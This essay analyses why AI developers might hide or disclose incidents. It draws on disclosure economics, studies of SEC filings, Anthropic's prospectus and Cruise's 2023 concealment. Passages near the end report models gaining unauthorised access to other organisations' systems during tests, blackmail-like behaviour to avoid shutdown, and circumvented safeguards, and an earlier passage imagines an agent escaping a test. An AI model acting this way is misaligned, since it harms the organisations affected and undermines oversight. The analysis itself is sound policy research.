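|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 21 months | $115 million | 0.3% |
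| Uber | 12 months | $148 million | 0.2% |
| Google | 7 months | $350 million | 0.04% |

Most of Yahoo's market value came from its stake in the Chinese company Alibaba, so its percentage would be about 2.4 percent if measured against only the $4.83 billion business that Verizon was buying. Even so, none of these payments threatened the company that made it. The consequences can be much more serious for an individual, as Sullivan's conviction shows, and an employee who expects to take the blame has a strong reason to hide an incident from everyone else.

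### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

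People can be frank with NASA because it has no power to punish them. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

Pilots also benefit from reporting. If they broke a rule by mistake, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. A pilot who expects never to be caught gains little from this protection, but few can be sure of that, because a controller may have noticed the mistake or radar may have recorded it. NASA also publishes safety alerts and a newsletter based on the reports, so people can see that somebody reads them.

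Reporting to the system is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often a mistake happens, and pilots may describe their own conduct too favorably. The system also doesn't protect anyone from the consequences of a crash. But it removes most of the reputational harm of reporting a near miss, because passengers never learn which airline was involved. This anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI. There are so few leading developers that readers could probably tell which one made an agent that escaped from a test and broke into three companies, even if the report didn't name the developer.

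### Incidents that never came out

Yahoo, Uber and Google are well-known examples of concealment because the incidents they hid became public. A company that hides an incident successfully never enters the data, so researchers can't calculate the average cost of hiding from known cases alone. Suppose companies hide 100 incidents, of which ten become known and cost $200 million each, while the rest cost nothing. The average cost is $200 million across the known cases but $20 million across all 100. If 90 had become known at the same cost, the average across all 100 would be $180 million, but researchers would still find $200 million per known case. Whether hiding an incident saves money depends heavily on the probability of discovery, which researchers can't estimate from the known cases.

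Amir and colleagues tried to correct for this in their original study. Security companies that investigate breaches for clients contribute anonymous records to a shared report, and the researchers compared these with the publicly known breaches in each industry. About 38 percent of the recorded breaches in the information industry were public, roughly eight times the average rate, which puts the average at around 5 percent. Many of the other 95 percent were probably trivial or happened at private businesses, so companies didn't necessarily hide them improperly. The study's main results barely changed after the correction, but the correction only adjusted for differences between industries. It could not detect whether companies within an industry were best at hiding their worst attacks.

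Researchers can also infer hidden information from patterns in what managers disclose. In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic applied a statistical model to companies' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that managers face some obstacle to disclosing in 35 percent of cases, such as having no useful information, and that informed managers withhold what they know 17 percent of the time. Out of 100 cases, then, managers could disclose in 65 and choose not to in about 11. They are also silent in the 35 cases with an obstacle, so they are hiding something in about 11 of 46 silent cases, or 24 percent.

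It would be unwise to apply that 24 percent to safety incidents. Researchers can compare a company's earlier forecasts and silences with the earnings it eventually publishes, but no company has to publish a final count of the incidents it didn't disclose.

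## When does a valuable reputation make it pay to hide an incident?

A company that has just found an incident doesn't know the discovery probability either, so it has to guess. It also has to consider what investors will infer from its silence. According to a well-known argument in economics, staying silent shouldn't help the company at all.

### Why silence should fail

A buyer who knows that a seller is withholding information will assume the worst and offer less. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, explains that the buyer keeps lowering the offer until the seller does better by revealing the information, however unfavourable it is.

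Suppose five AI developers have each had one incident, and investors know this but not how serious each incident was. Publishing the incidents would reduce the developers' values by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. If all five stay silent, investors can't tell them apart and mark each down by the average, 3 percent. The developers with the 1 and 2 percent incidents do better by publishing. Once they have, the average among the silent developers is 4 percent, so the developer with the 3 percent incident publishes too. The average then rises to 4.5 percent, and the developer with the 4 percent incident follows. Investors can now infer that the last silent developer had the worst incident, so it gains nothing by staying silent. Economists call this unravelling.

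### Why silence often works anyway

Unravelling requires investors to know that a company has something to disclose. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). When investors are unsure whether a manager has any news, one with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with none.

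A developer that has had no incident has nothing to publish and can't easily prove that nothing happened. If fifteen such developers join the five above and everyone stays silent, the average markdown is only 0.75 percent. That is less than the 1 percent the developer with the mildest incident would lose by publishing, so all five keep quiet, and each clean developer loses 0.75 percent on suspicion of hiding an incident. With only five clean developers, the markdown would start at 1.5 percent, and the developer with the 1 percent incident would publish while the other four with incidents stayed silent.

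After Anthropic, Google and Meta all confirmed intrusions in 2026, investors had more reason to be suspicious of a developer that reported none.

Investors can sometimes tell afterwards that a company hid bad news. Jung and Kwon suggest that if bad news comes out independently and managers then release details showing it is less bad than people feared, they were probably withholding information. A developer that answers a leak within an hour with a complete timeline may calm investors about the incident while also showing them how long it had known.

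Unravelling can also stop because disclosure is expensive, as Verrecchia showed in 1983. Publishing an incident may invite lawsuits, help rivals or give attackers useful details. Suppose publishing costs each of the original five developers a further 0.6 percent of its value. The developers with the three mildest incidents still publish. The developer with the second-worst incident would lose 4.6 percent by publishing but only 4.5 percent by staying silent alongside the developer with the worst, so both stay silent.

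However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that even when disclosure is costly, companies may still disclose everything if very large losses are common enough. Suppose the worst incident in the example would cost 20 percent instead of 5. The average markdown for silence then starts at 6 percent, so even the developer that would lose 4.6 percent by publishing prefers to publish. Investors who can imagine an AI disaster might therefore push developers to admit ordinary failures. But adding the fifteen clean developers back lowers the markdown to 1.5 percent. Publishing even the mildest incident costs 1.6 percent, so every developer stays silent.

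Managers do publish a lot of bad news. The same paper fitted its model to managers' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which the older models can't explain. It attributes them to disclosure costs that vary between companies, with each company alone knowing its own. A silent developer might therefore be hiding a terrible incident, or a mild one that would be unusually expensive to disclose.

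Disclosure can even be more common when costs are higher. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models investors who read reports imperfectly, so a mediocre company that discloses may pass for a better one. If nearly every company discloses, investors take a silent company to be one of the very worst, and a company will pay a lot to avoid that. This result holds in only one of the model's two possible outcomes, the one with frequent disclosure, and it isn't obvious that AI developers disclose that often yet.

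### A break-even rule

The examples so far ignore the possibility that someone exposes the incident. Let D be what a company loses if it discloses an incident, and H what it loses if it hides the incident and outsiders discover it. Let F be the fine for hiding it and p the discovery probability. If a secret that lasts costs nothing, hiding costs p × (H + F) on average, so it pays when

p × (H + F) < D

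The break-even probability is D/(H + F). A legal duty to report raises F but doesn't remove the calculation. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies under such a duty still weigh the costs and benefits of complying.

Companies lost an average of 0.7 percent of their value over the 30 trading days after cyberattacks they disclosed, and 3.6 percent after attacks that outsiders revealed. If we use these figures for D and H as an illustration, then for a developer worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, D is $12.25 billion and H is $63 billion. With no fine, hiding the incident pays if the chance of discovery is below about 19 percent.

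| Company's value | D | H | Break-even, no fine | Break-even, $1 billion fine | Fine that lowers break-even to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.07 billion | $0.36 billion | 19% | 5% | $0.34 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.6 billion | 19% | 15% | $3.4 billion |
| $1.75 trillion | $12.25 billion | $63 billion | 19% | 19% | $59.5 billion |

If D and H are fixed shares of a company's value, a more valuable reputation raises both in the same proportion and leaves the break-even unchanged. But a fixed fine becomes smaller relative to both. A $1 billion fine would deter the smallest company in the table from hiding most incidents but would barely affect the largest company.

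What the reputation is for may matter more than its size. Customers might give a developer known for careful testing the benefit of the doubt when it admits a failure, so that D is only 0.5 percent. A developer that sells itself on honesty might lose 5 percent if outsiders caught it hiding something. Either change alone would reduce the break-even discovery probability to about 14 percent. A reputation for never failing raises the break-even. If the first admission cost 1.5 percent, hiding would pay up to a discovery probability of 42 percent.

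The 19 percent break-even is probably too low for cyberattacks. D and H should describe the same incident, but withheld attacks seem to have been worse than disclosed ones, which would inflate H. Amir and colleagues' severity-adjusted penalty for concealment is about 1.2 percentage points, which lowers H to 1.9 percent and raises the break-even to 37 percent. One of their tests suggested that discovery costs a company no more than disclosure. If so, and if there is no fine, hiding pays unless discovery is certain, because at worst the company takes the same loss later.

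The rule also assumes that investors never mark down a silent company. If they do, by an amount S, the break-even becomes

(D − S) / (H + F − S)

With S at 0.1 percent, the break-even in the illustration drops from 19 to 17 percent. If S reaches 0.7 percent, hiding never pays, as in the unravelling argument.

Very serious incidents are the ones outsiders most need to hear about, but they can also be the most tempting to hide, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this limit among the distortions that weaken AI developers' incentives to take care. It also weakens their incentive to disclose. Suppose admitting a flaw would force a developer to withdraw its main product and would cost it half its value. Even if discovery destroyed the company, H + F would be only twice D, so hiding would pay if the probability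 of discovery were below 50 percent.

### Why larger damages may not help

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, derives a similar rule for a seller who keeps quiet about bad news, so that the buyer pays too much. If someone finds out, the seller returns the overpayment and pays damages of m times that amount. Hiding pays when

p × (1 + m) < 1

With no extra damages, m is zero and hiding again pays unless discovery is certain. To match the 19 percent break-even, m would have to be about 4.1. But Dye notes that investors in securities lawsuits typically recover much less than they lost, which makes m negative. If investors recovered half their losses, the seller would gain by hiding even if discovery were certain. Unlike a seller who leaves after the sale, however, an AI developer usually has customers to lose.

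In the published version of the paper, *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) found the more surprising result that the seller discloses less often as damages increase or discovery becomes more likely. Buyers know they will be compensated if the seller is caught hiding bad news, so they pay more when the seller is silent, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to a regulator wouldn't have this side effect because it doesn't compensate the buyers. Sufficiently large damages would still deter hiding, but the earlier version assumes that expected damages are too small to make it unprofitable.

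A regulator could instead make reporting cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that self-reporting saves the cost of finding offenders and replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one. If a company faces a 20 percent chance of a $100 million fine, a $20 million charge for reporting leaves its expected penalty unchanged. But if the report becomes public, the company also loses D. The $20 million charge could therefore still discourage reporting unless the regulator lowers it or keeps reports confidential.

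### How long the secret has to last

Discovery becomes more likely as time passes. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent each year, the cumulative chance is 19 percent after two years, 41 percent after five and 65 percent after ten. With the illustrative break-even of 19.4 percent, an executive gains by hiding the incident if they will sell every share within two years, but loses if they must hold the shares for longer.

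For an executive with $100 million of shares, disclosure costs $0.7 million immediately. Hiding the incident costs an average of $0.36 million if the executive sells after a year, but $2.3 million if the executive has to wait ten years. Share pay can therefore encourage either choice, depending on when the executive can sell. Amir and colleagues found that companies withheld more attacks when top executives owned more shares and options. This is consistent with executives planning to sell soon, but doesn't show that they were. Executives who hide incidents also risk prosecution, as happened to Uber's security chief, and this can matter far more to them than a few percent on their shares.

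Fundraising can give a developer a short-term reason to hide an incident. Suppose that admitting an incident a week before a share sale would delay the sale and cost 2 percent of the developer's value instead of 0.7 percent. The break-even would rise from 19 to 56 percent, but it would drop back after the sale, so this is mainly a reason to delay disclosure until then. New shareholders may also react more angrily to an incident that the developer hid from them during the sale. If that doubled H, the break-even would be 28 percent, which is still above 19 percent.

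In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model when managers disclose bad news if outside news could expose it at any moment and trigger a costly lawsuit. When an asset has a fixed life, such as a patented product, managers delay bad news and release it in a cluster shortly before that life ends. The AI equivalent might be a developer that describes a model's worst failures just as it retires the model, when few customers still depend on it.

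In their model, the threat of lawsuits doesn't make companies disclose all their bad news. If every company with bad news disclosed it, investors would treat silence as proof that a company had no bad news. A company with bad news could then get a higher share price by staying quiet. So in equilibrium, companies with bad news disclose it only some of the time.

The people who know about an incident can also reveal it. If n people know and each has an independent chance r of leaking it, then

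p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at only 1 percent, p passes the 19.4 percent break-even once 22 people know, and reaches 63 percent when 100 know. Leaks aren't independent, because one resignation or a bad internal meeting can affect a whole team. Still, a large developer would struggle to keep an incident from dozens of engineers, and trying would withhold the details from people who might prevent the next one.

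Rewards for whistle-blowers increase the chance of a leak. Marinovic and Varas describe how four employees of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline told the US government that the company had concealed two studies of its diabetes drug Avandia. In 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion, in a settlement that also covered other drugs. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a whistle-blower can receive 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the case. Someone who reported a concealed AI incident could receive this reward only if the concealment led to a false claim for government money.

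In Marinovic and Varas's model, even generous rewards for whistle-blowers can't eliminate concealment, because investigating a company is costly. If no company hid anything, whistle-blowers would have no reason to investigate, and companies could then hide things safely.

### Hiding more than one incident

A developer that tests many agents will have more than one incident. Suppose it has five, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming public if hidden. Hiding only one would pay, because the expected loss is 0.36 percent of the company's value, compared with 0.7 percent for disclosing it. But if the developer hides all five, the chance that at least one becomes public is 41 percent, and the resulting investigation may uncover the rest.

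If investors take off 3.6 percent for each hidden incident, hiding all five costs an average of 7.4 percent, while disclosing them costs 3.5 percent. But if investors decide once that the company is dishonest and take off 3.6 percent in total, hiding all five costs an average of 1.5 percent. A developer that expects a single punishment has little reason to stop hiding incidents after the first.

Hiding incidents also makes it more damaging to disclose the next one. If a developer has hidden four incidents and announces a fifth, reporters may ask whether there were others. Managers who hid one incident because it seemed trivial may therefore feel they have to hide later ones too.

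### A reputation shared with rivals

AI developers share part of their reputation with the rest of the industry. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage every developer's reputation. Trout calls this a collective action problem, since each company bears the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rivals.

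Disclosure has the same problem when one company's near miss could teach the others something. Suppose four developers of equal value would each lose 30 percent of that value in an industry-wide disaster. One of them could publish a near miss, which would reduce the chance of the disaster by one percentage point but cost that developer 0.7 percent of its value. The lower risk would be worth 0.3 percent to each developer, or 1.2 percent of one company's value in total. The developer stays silent because it would lose more than it gained, although publishing would have left the four together better off by 0.5 percent of one company's value.

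Rivals won't always welcome a public warning about another developer's failure, because it can frighten customers away from AI in general. They might prefer to share the technical lesson privately. That would protect the industry's reputation and might prevent accidents, but investors and the public would know less.

Sometimes the reputation at risk is a client's. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes an AI company that supplies a model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier benefits from a safer model only through the fees it can negotiate, so it may invest too little in safety. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

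A supplier in that position has little to fear from public embarrassment, but it has a reason to hide failures from its clients, who might demand lower fees. The travel agency may not want publicity either, so an error could stay private even after both companies know about it.

### What is a name for candour worth?

The break-even rule treats disclosure purely as a loss, but it may also improve a company's reputation for honesty. If that improvement is worth B, hiding pays only when

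p × (H + F) < D − B

In the illustration, a B of 0.3 percent would reduce the break-even from 19 to 11 percent. If B were at least 0.7 percent, the developer should disclose even an incident it was certain it could hide.

Candour could be worth that much because customers and investors have to take much else on trust. They can't inspect most of a developer's tests, and they want to know whether a year without reported incidents was actually safe. Verrecchia's survey describes models in which a manager weighs the immediate effect of a report against the credibility gained or lost when more information arrives. If a developer has admitted past failures, governments may accept its safety claims with fewer checks, or clients may sign contracts sooner.

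A policy of disclosing every incident can also separate safe companies from unsafe ones. Suppose a reputation for candour is worth 2 percent of a developer's value each year, and each disclosed incident costs 0.7 percent. A developer with one incident a year gains by publishing it, but one with six would lose 4.2 percent by publishing them all, which is more than the reputation is worth. Early disclosure then builds trust because a company with a worse record would lose money by copying it.

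But an unsafe company can copy only part of the policy. It can publish one incident, preferably one in which the agent showed impressive ability and then stopped itself, and leave out the other five. Readers who see only the published incident can't distinguish this company from the safe one, so both get credit for honesty. The unsafe company may even get more credit if it has more incidents to choose from and picks the most flattering.

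A developer can also appear candid by reporting vaguely. Verrecchia discusses models in which a manager can't lie but can be imprecise, for instance by promising earnings of at least $1 a share. Sceptical investors then assume the worst that the statement allows. A developer that reports "limited access to an external system" should face the same scepticism, but only readers who know what it could have reported will notice what is missing.

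Comparing a developer's published list of incidents with those that outsiders found independently gives a rough check on how selectively it discloses them. Suppose a developer has published nine incidents and outsiders have found ten, eight of which are on its list. The developer has apparently disclosed about 80 percent of its incidents, which implies a total of about eleven (9 × 10/8). If only three of the ten were on the list, the same calculation would give a total of thirty.

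A calculating company could do well on this check. Under the break-even rule, a developer has the strongest reason to disclose the incidents that others are likely to find, so its list may closely match the outsiders' list while its internal failures stay secret. A better test would have an outsider compare the published list with the company's internal logs, using a definition of an incident that the developer fixed before it knew what the logs would contain.

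## Do AI incidents appear in companies' securities filings?

Few outsiders see a developer's internal logs, but anyone can compare press reports of AI incidents with what listed companies later told investors. In the United States, most listed companies file with the SEC an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and, after certain important events, a current report (Form 8-K). Two studies from autumn 2026 found many general warnings about AI in these filings but very few actual incidents.

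### The incidents that companies named

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports. It contained 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 American listed companies that had developed or used the AI system involved. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the matched incidents. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

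| What the company told investors | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reported only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Warned in general terms about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

For 300 incidents, or 97.7 percent, investors therefore got a general warning or nothing. Only 84 of the 278 warnings matched both the technology and the harm involved in the incident. If a chatbot had given someone dangerous medical advice, for example, a warning that chatbots might infringe copyright would match the technology but not the harm.

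Zillow and General Motors reported the largest costs among the exceptions. Zillow, a property website, used an algorithm to price houses that it bought and resold. It closed that business and reported a write-down of about $304 million. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its driverless taxi company, which had suspended operations after an accident in October 2023. The other disclosures, by General Motors, Meta and Tesla, mostly concerned lawsuits and investigations.

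Zillow's loss had to appear in its accounts because Zillow owned the houses. Houses held for resale are a recorded asset, and a company must write them down when it expects to sell them for less than they cost. A chatbot error that damages only a company's reputation doesn't reduce any recorded asset. This may partly explain why the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content, and its 57 errors by generative AI, led to no substantive disclosure.

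It is unclear whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than mild ones. They disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents (4.8 percent) and four of the 215 mildest (1.9 percent). With only seven disclosures in total, the statistical test had less than a one in four chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

The researchers may also have overlooked some disclosures. To check, they read every relevant filing for 40 incidents they had classified as undisclosed, and found no mistakes. But only 20 of the 40 came from the large group with general warnings, and 20 correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent for that group. Even at that rate, more than 80 percent of all incidents would have no substantive disclosure.

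### Did companies warn of the harm beforehand?

A company can warn investors about a kind of harm before an incident happens. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how often companies had done so. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations, discrimination and false information. The models' labels closely matched those of human coders on samples of both.

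For each incident, the researchers looked for its risk type in the company's filings from before the incident (the latest annual report and any later quarterly reports) and after it (the next periodic report and any current report about the incident). They could do this for 1,901 incidents. The company disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven. In the other 950, half of the total, it disclosed the risk type neither before nor after.

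Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet disclosed that type of risk in its reports before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Neither report mentioned harm to the supply of news and information, so this incident counts as undisclosed.

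The 50 percent figure is compatible with the 97.7 percent in the smaller study because Allmendinger and colleagues count a general warning as disclosure. For example, before Microsoft's Bing chatbot began inventing facts in long conversations, Microsoft had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as a match. In a sample of 94 incidents with a matching warning, one of the coders judged that 46 of the warnings concerned the same kind of system or use as the incident, 43 were general and five didn't fit.

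The studies agree that companies rarely report actual incidents. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. In 23 other cases, they changed an existing warning to refer to the incident's technology, product or harm. Far more often, they left the warning as it was or made changes that added nothing about the risk. Presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can expose a company to legal action.

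In January 2026, for example, Meta warned investors in a filing that its AI tools exposed it to "increased and novel risks and vulnerabilities". In April, hackers began tricking its AI support assistant into resetting passwords, and took over Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. Meta revised its warnings in the next report but did not mention that hackers had used one of its own AI tools. Allmendinger and colleagues classified the changes as unspecific.

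### Why more incidents now match a warning

The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, as companies started giving investors a longer list of AI risks. Companies did not become much more open about their own failures in that time.

At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, 13 percent of the companies in the study disclosed any harm from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, 57 percent did. Companies in the study began disclosing a new type of AI risk 972 times, and 94 percent of these disclosures came in 2023 or later. Over a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, when many companies published their annual reports. Only 6 percent of the new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Companies seem to have added warnings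 because AI was suddenly being widely discussed, and perhaps because their lawyers had read other companies' reports.

The number of undisclosed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, while the number with a matching warning rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. With 25 undisclosed and 70 disclosed, the undisclosed share is 26 percent. The share fell mainly because the databases recorded many more incidents of kinds that companies now warn about.

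Cybersecurity offers a precedent for risk warnings becoming less informative as more companies include them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' warnings were once associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened.

### Which harms become investors' business

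Companies disclosed the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, meaning cases in which an AI system makes errors, proves unreliable or comes under attack. They did so for only 2 percent of harms to society, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power. The share of system failures whose risk type was not disclosed fell from 61 percent in 2016–19 to 19 percent in 2024–26. For harms to society, that share was 99 percent before 2024 and has been 96 percent since.

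A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year and counted how often a prior warning still matched.

| Type of incident | Company had warned beforehand | Expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Harms to society | 1% | 29% |

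Long lists of warnings could therefore explain most of the coverage of system failures, which is only eight points above the shuffled figure. But they can't explain why harms to society are almost absent, since chance alone would have matched more than a quarter of them.

The figure for harms to society depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. If they use seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share drops from 98 to 58 percent. The broad categories seem too generous to the companies, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as a warning about damage to the news media. Still, they narrow the gap between the two kinds of harm from 65 points to 25, so the 2 percent disclosure rate is not a precise measure.

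Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. Customers can leave after a system failure, and people whose privacy a company has violated can sue, but nobody has a claim when disinformation damages public debate. The wording of the warnings supports this explanation. For 951 incidents, the company disclosed the risk type at some point, and for 365 of these, the relevant passages described harm only to the company itself, through fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. The British evidence on share prices showed a similar division between customers and outsiders.

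Some results fit the explanation less well. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of its 72, although their systems had injured workers or failed users. Perhaps AI failures are too small a part of such large businesses to interest investors. Tesla, which sells cars with driver-assistance software, had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents. Companies also left out 42 percent of fraud and manipulation incidents, a category that includes fake celebrity advertisements on Facebook. Victims bear most of the losses from these incidents, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post.

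The study also measured only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. If a risk type is missing from the filings, the harm may have cost the company nothing, or it may have had a cost that the company didn't disclose to investors.

### Why missing incidents don't prove concealment

Both studies depend on databases of publicly known incidents, so they can't include incidents that companies have kept hidden. Investors could have read about most of the incidents they do include in the press. Companies may also have discussed them in blog posts or on calls with analysts, which neither study searched. The studies measure how often companies put bad news that is already public into their securities filings. This is weak evidence about under-reporting, because a company that left an incident out of its filings may have described it openly elsewhere.

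Many of the incidents were also probably too small to be material. Even a loss the size of Zillow's would be about 0.007 percent of Alphabet's $4.1 trillion market value in September 2026, and one misleading answer from a chatbot costs far less. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period Chincholikar and Chawla studied, and they stress that their results don't imply that any company broke the law.

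But immateriality is a better defence for omitting one incident than for omitting a long series. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 86 incidents to Alphabet. Each may have been trivial to shareholders, yet together they could be evidence of how carefully the company tests its products. Investors could not have reconstructed that record from Alphabet's filings.

The biggest gap in these studies is that they leave out independent developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents are among the most important here. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was among the unlisted companies with the most.

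Even among listed companies, the results provide little evidence about selling AI models to others. Chincholikar and Chawla found no substantive disclosure for the 58 incidents in which the company had developed the system but hadn't used it itself. All seven disclosures came from the other 249 incidents, a rate of about 2.8 percent. The difference could be due to chance, since even if that rate applied to both kinds of incident, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no disclosures among the 58.

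### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, giving investors their first full set of risk factors from one of the leading independent AI developers. The risk factors fill about 90 of roughly 300 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

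Much of the section concerns things that might happen. Anthropic warns that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention", for instance because their goals differ from what people intended. In a more specific warning quoted by Nolan, the company says that Claude writes much of its code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic incident might cost more than the insurance industry could cover, and that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

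ABC News quotes the company as saying that these risks could harm its "reputation and brand", which it lists ahead of its finances. Nolan reports that the company also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk factor.

Anthropic also names events, disclosing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case from the prospectus, in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. The company acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, sometimes in attempts to avoid being shut down. It tells investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

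This counts as incident-specific disclosure by Chincholikar and Chawla's standard, and they found such disclosure for only 1.3 percent of incidents. But they did not search prospectuses, and a company selling shares for the first time has unusually strong reasons to mention known problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had also publicly described all four incidents by 9 September, nearly seven weeks before the filing. Leaving them out would have looked evasive without hiding anything, so their inclusion reveals little about how Anthropic would treat an incident that nobody else knew about.

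According to Mills, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In this respect, the prospectus is milder than Anthropic's September assessment, in which the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both statements can be true, since a model can stick to its task and still be reckless, but a customer deciding whether to give Claude access to its network would want to know both.

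Other large companies more often warn investors about reputation than about particular events. The Conference Board found in 2025 that 38 percent of S&P 500 companies, about 190, cited reputational risk from AI. Most of them use AI rather than develop it, and many may never have had a serious incident. Their warnings suggest that managers expect investors to care about how an AI failure could damage a company's reputation, but we can't tell from the count whether this expectation makes managers more careful or more secretive.

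Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been. Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary. Both may be right, because Anthropic was specific about what its models had done but could still have understated how dangerous it believes later models might be.

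In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that Anthropic had said little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. A longer list of risk factors wouldn't meet that objection, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to people buying shares.

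## Which incidents have AI developers reported themselves, and which did others reveal?

The delay between an incident and its publication includes the time the company takes to find out and the time it then stays quiet. Only the second period counts as under-reporting. In two cases from 2023, the companies knew about the incidents long before the public did.

### Cruise and OpenAI in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's statements to the press described the collision but left out the dragging.

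When Cruise met regulators the day after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Staff played officials a video of the accident, but a bad internet connection may have kept them from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

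The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators but did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report with federal road-safety officials. Its state and federal penalties came to about $2.1 million, but losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had given a complete account, since the DMV also objected to the cars themselves.

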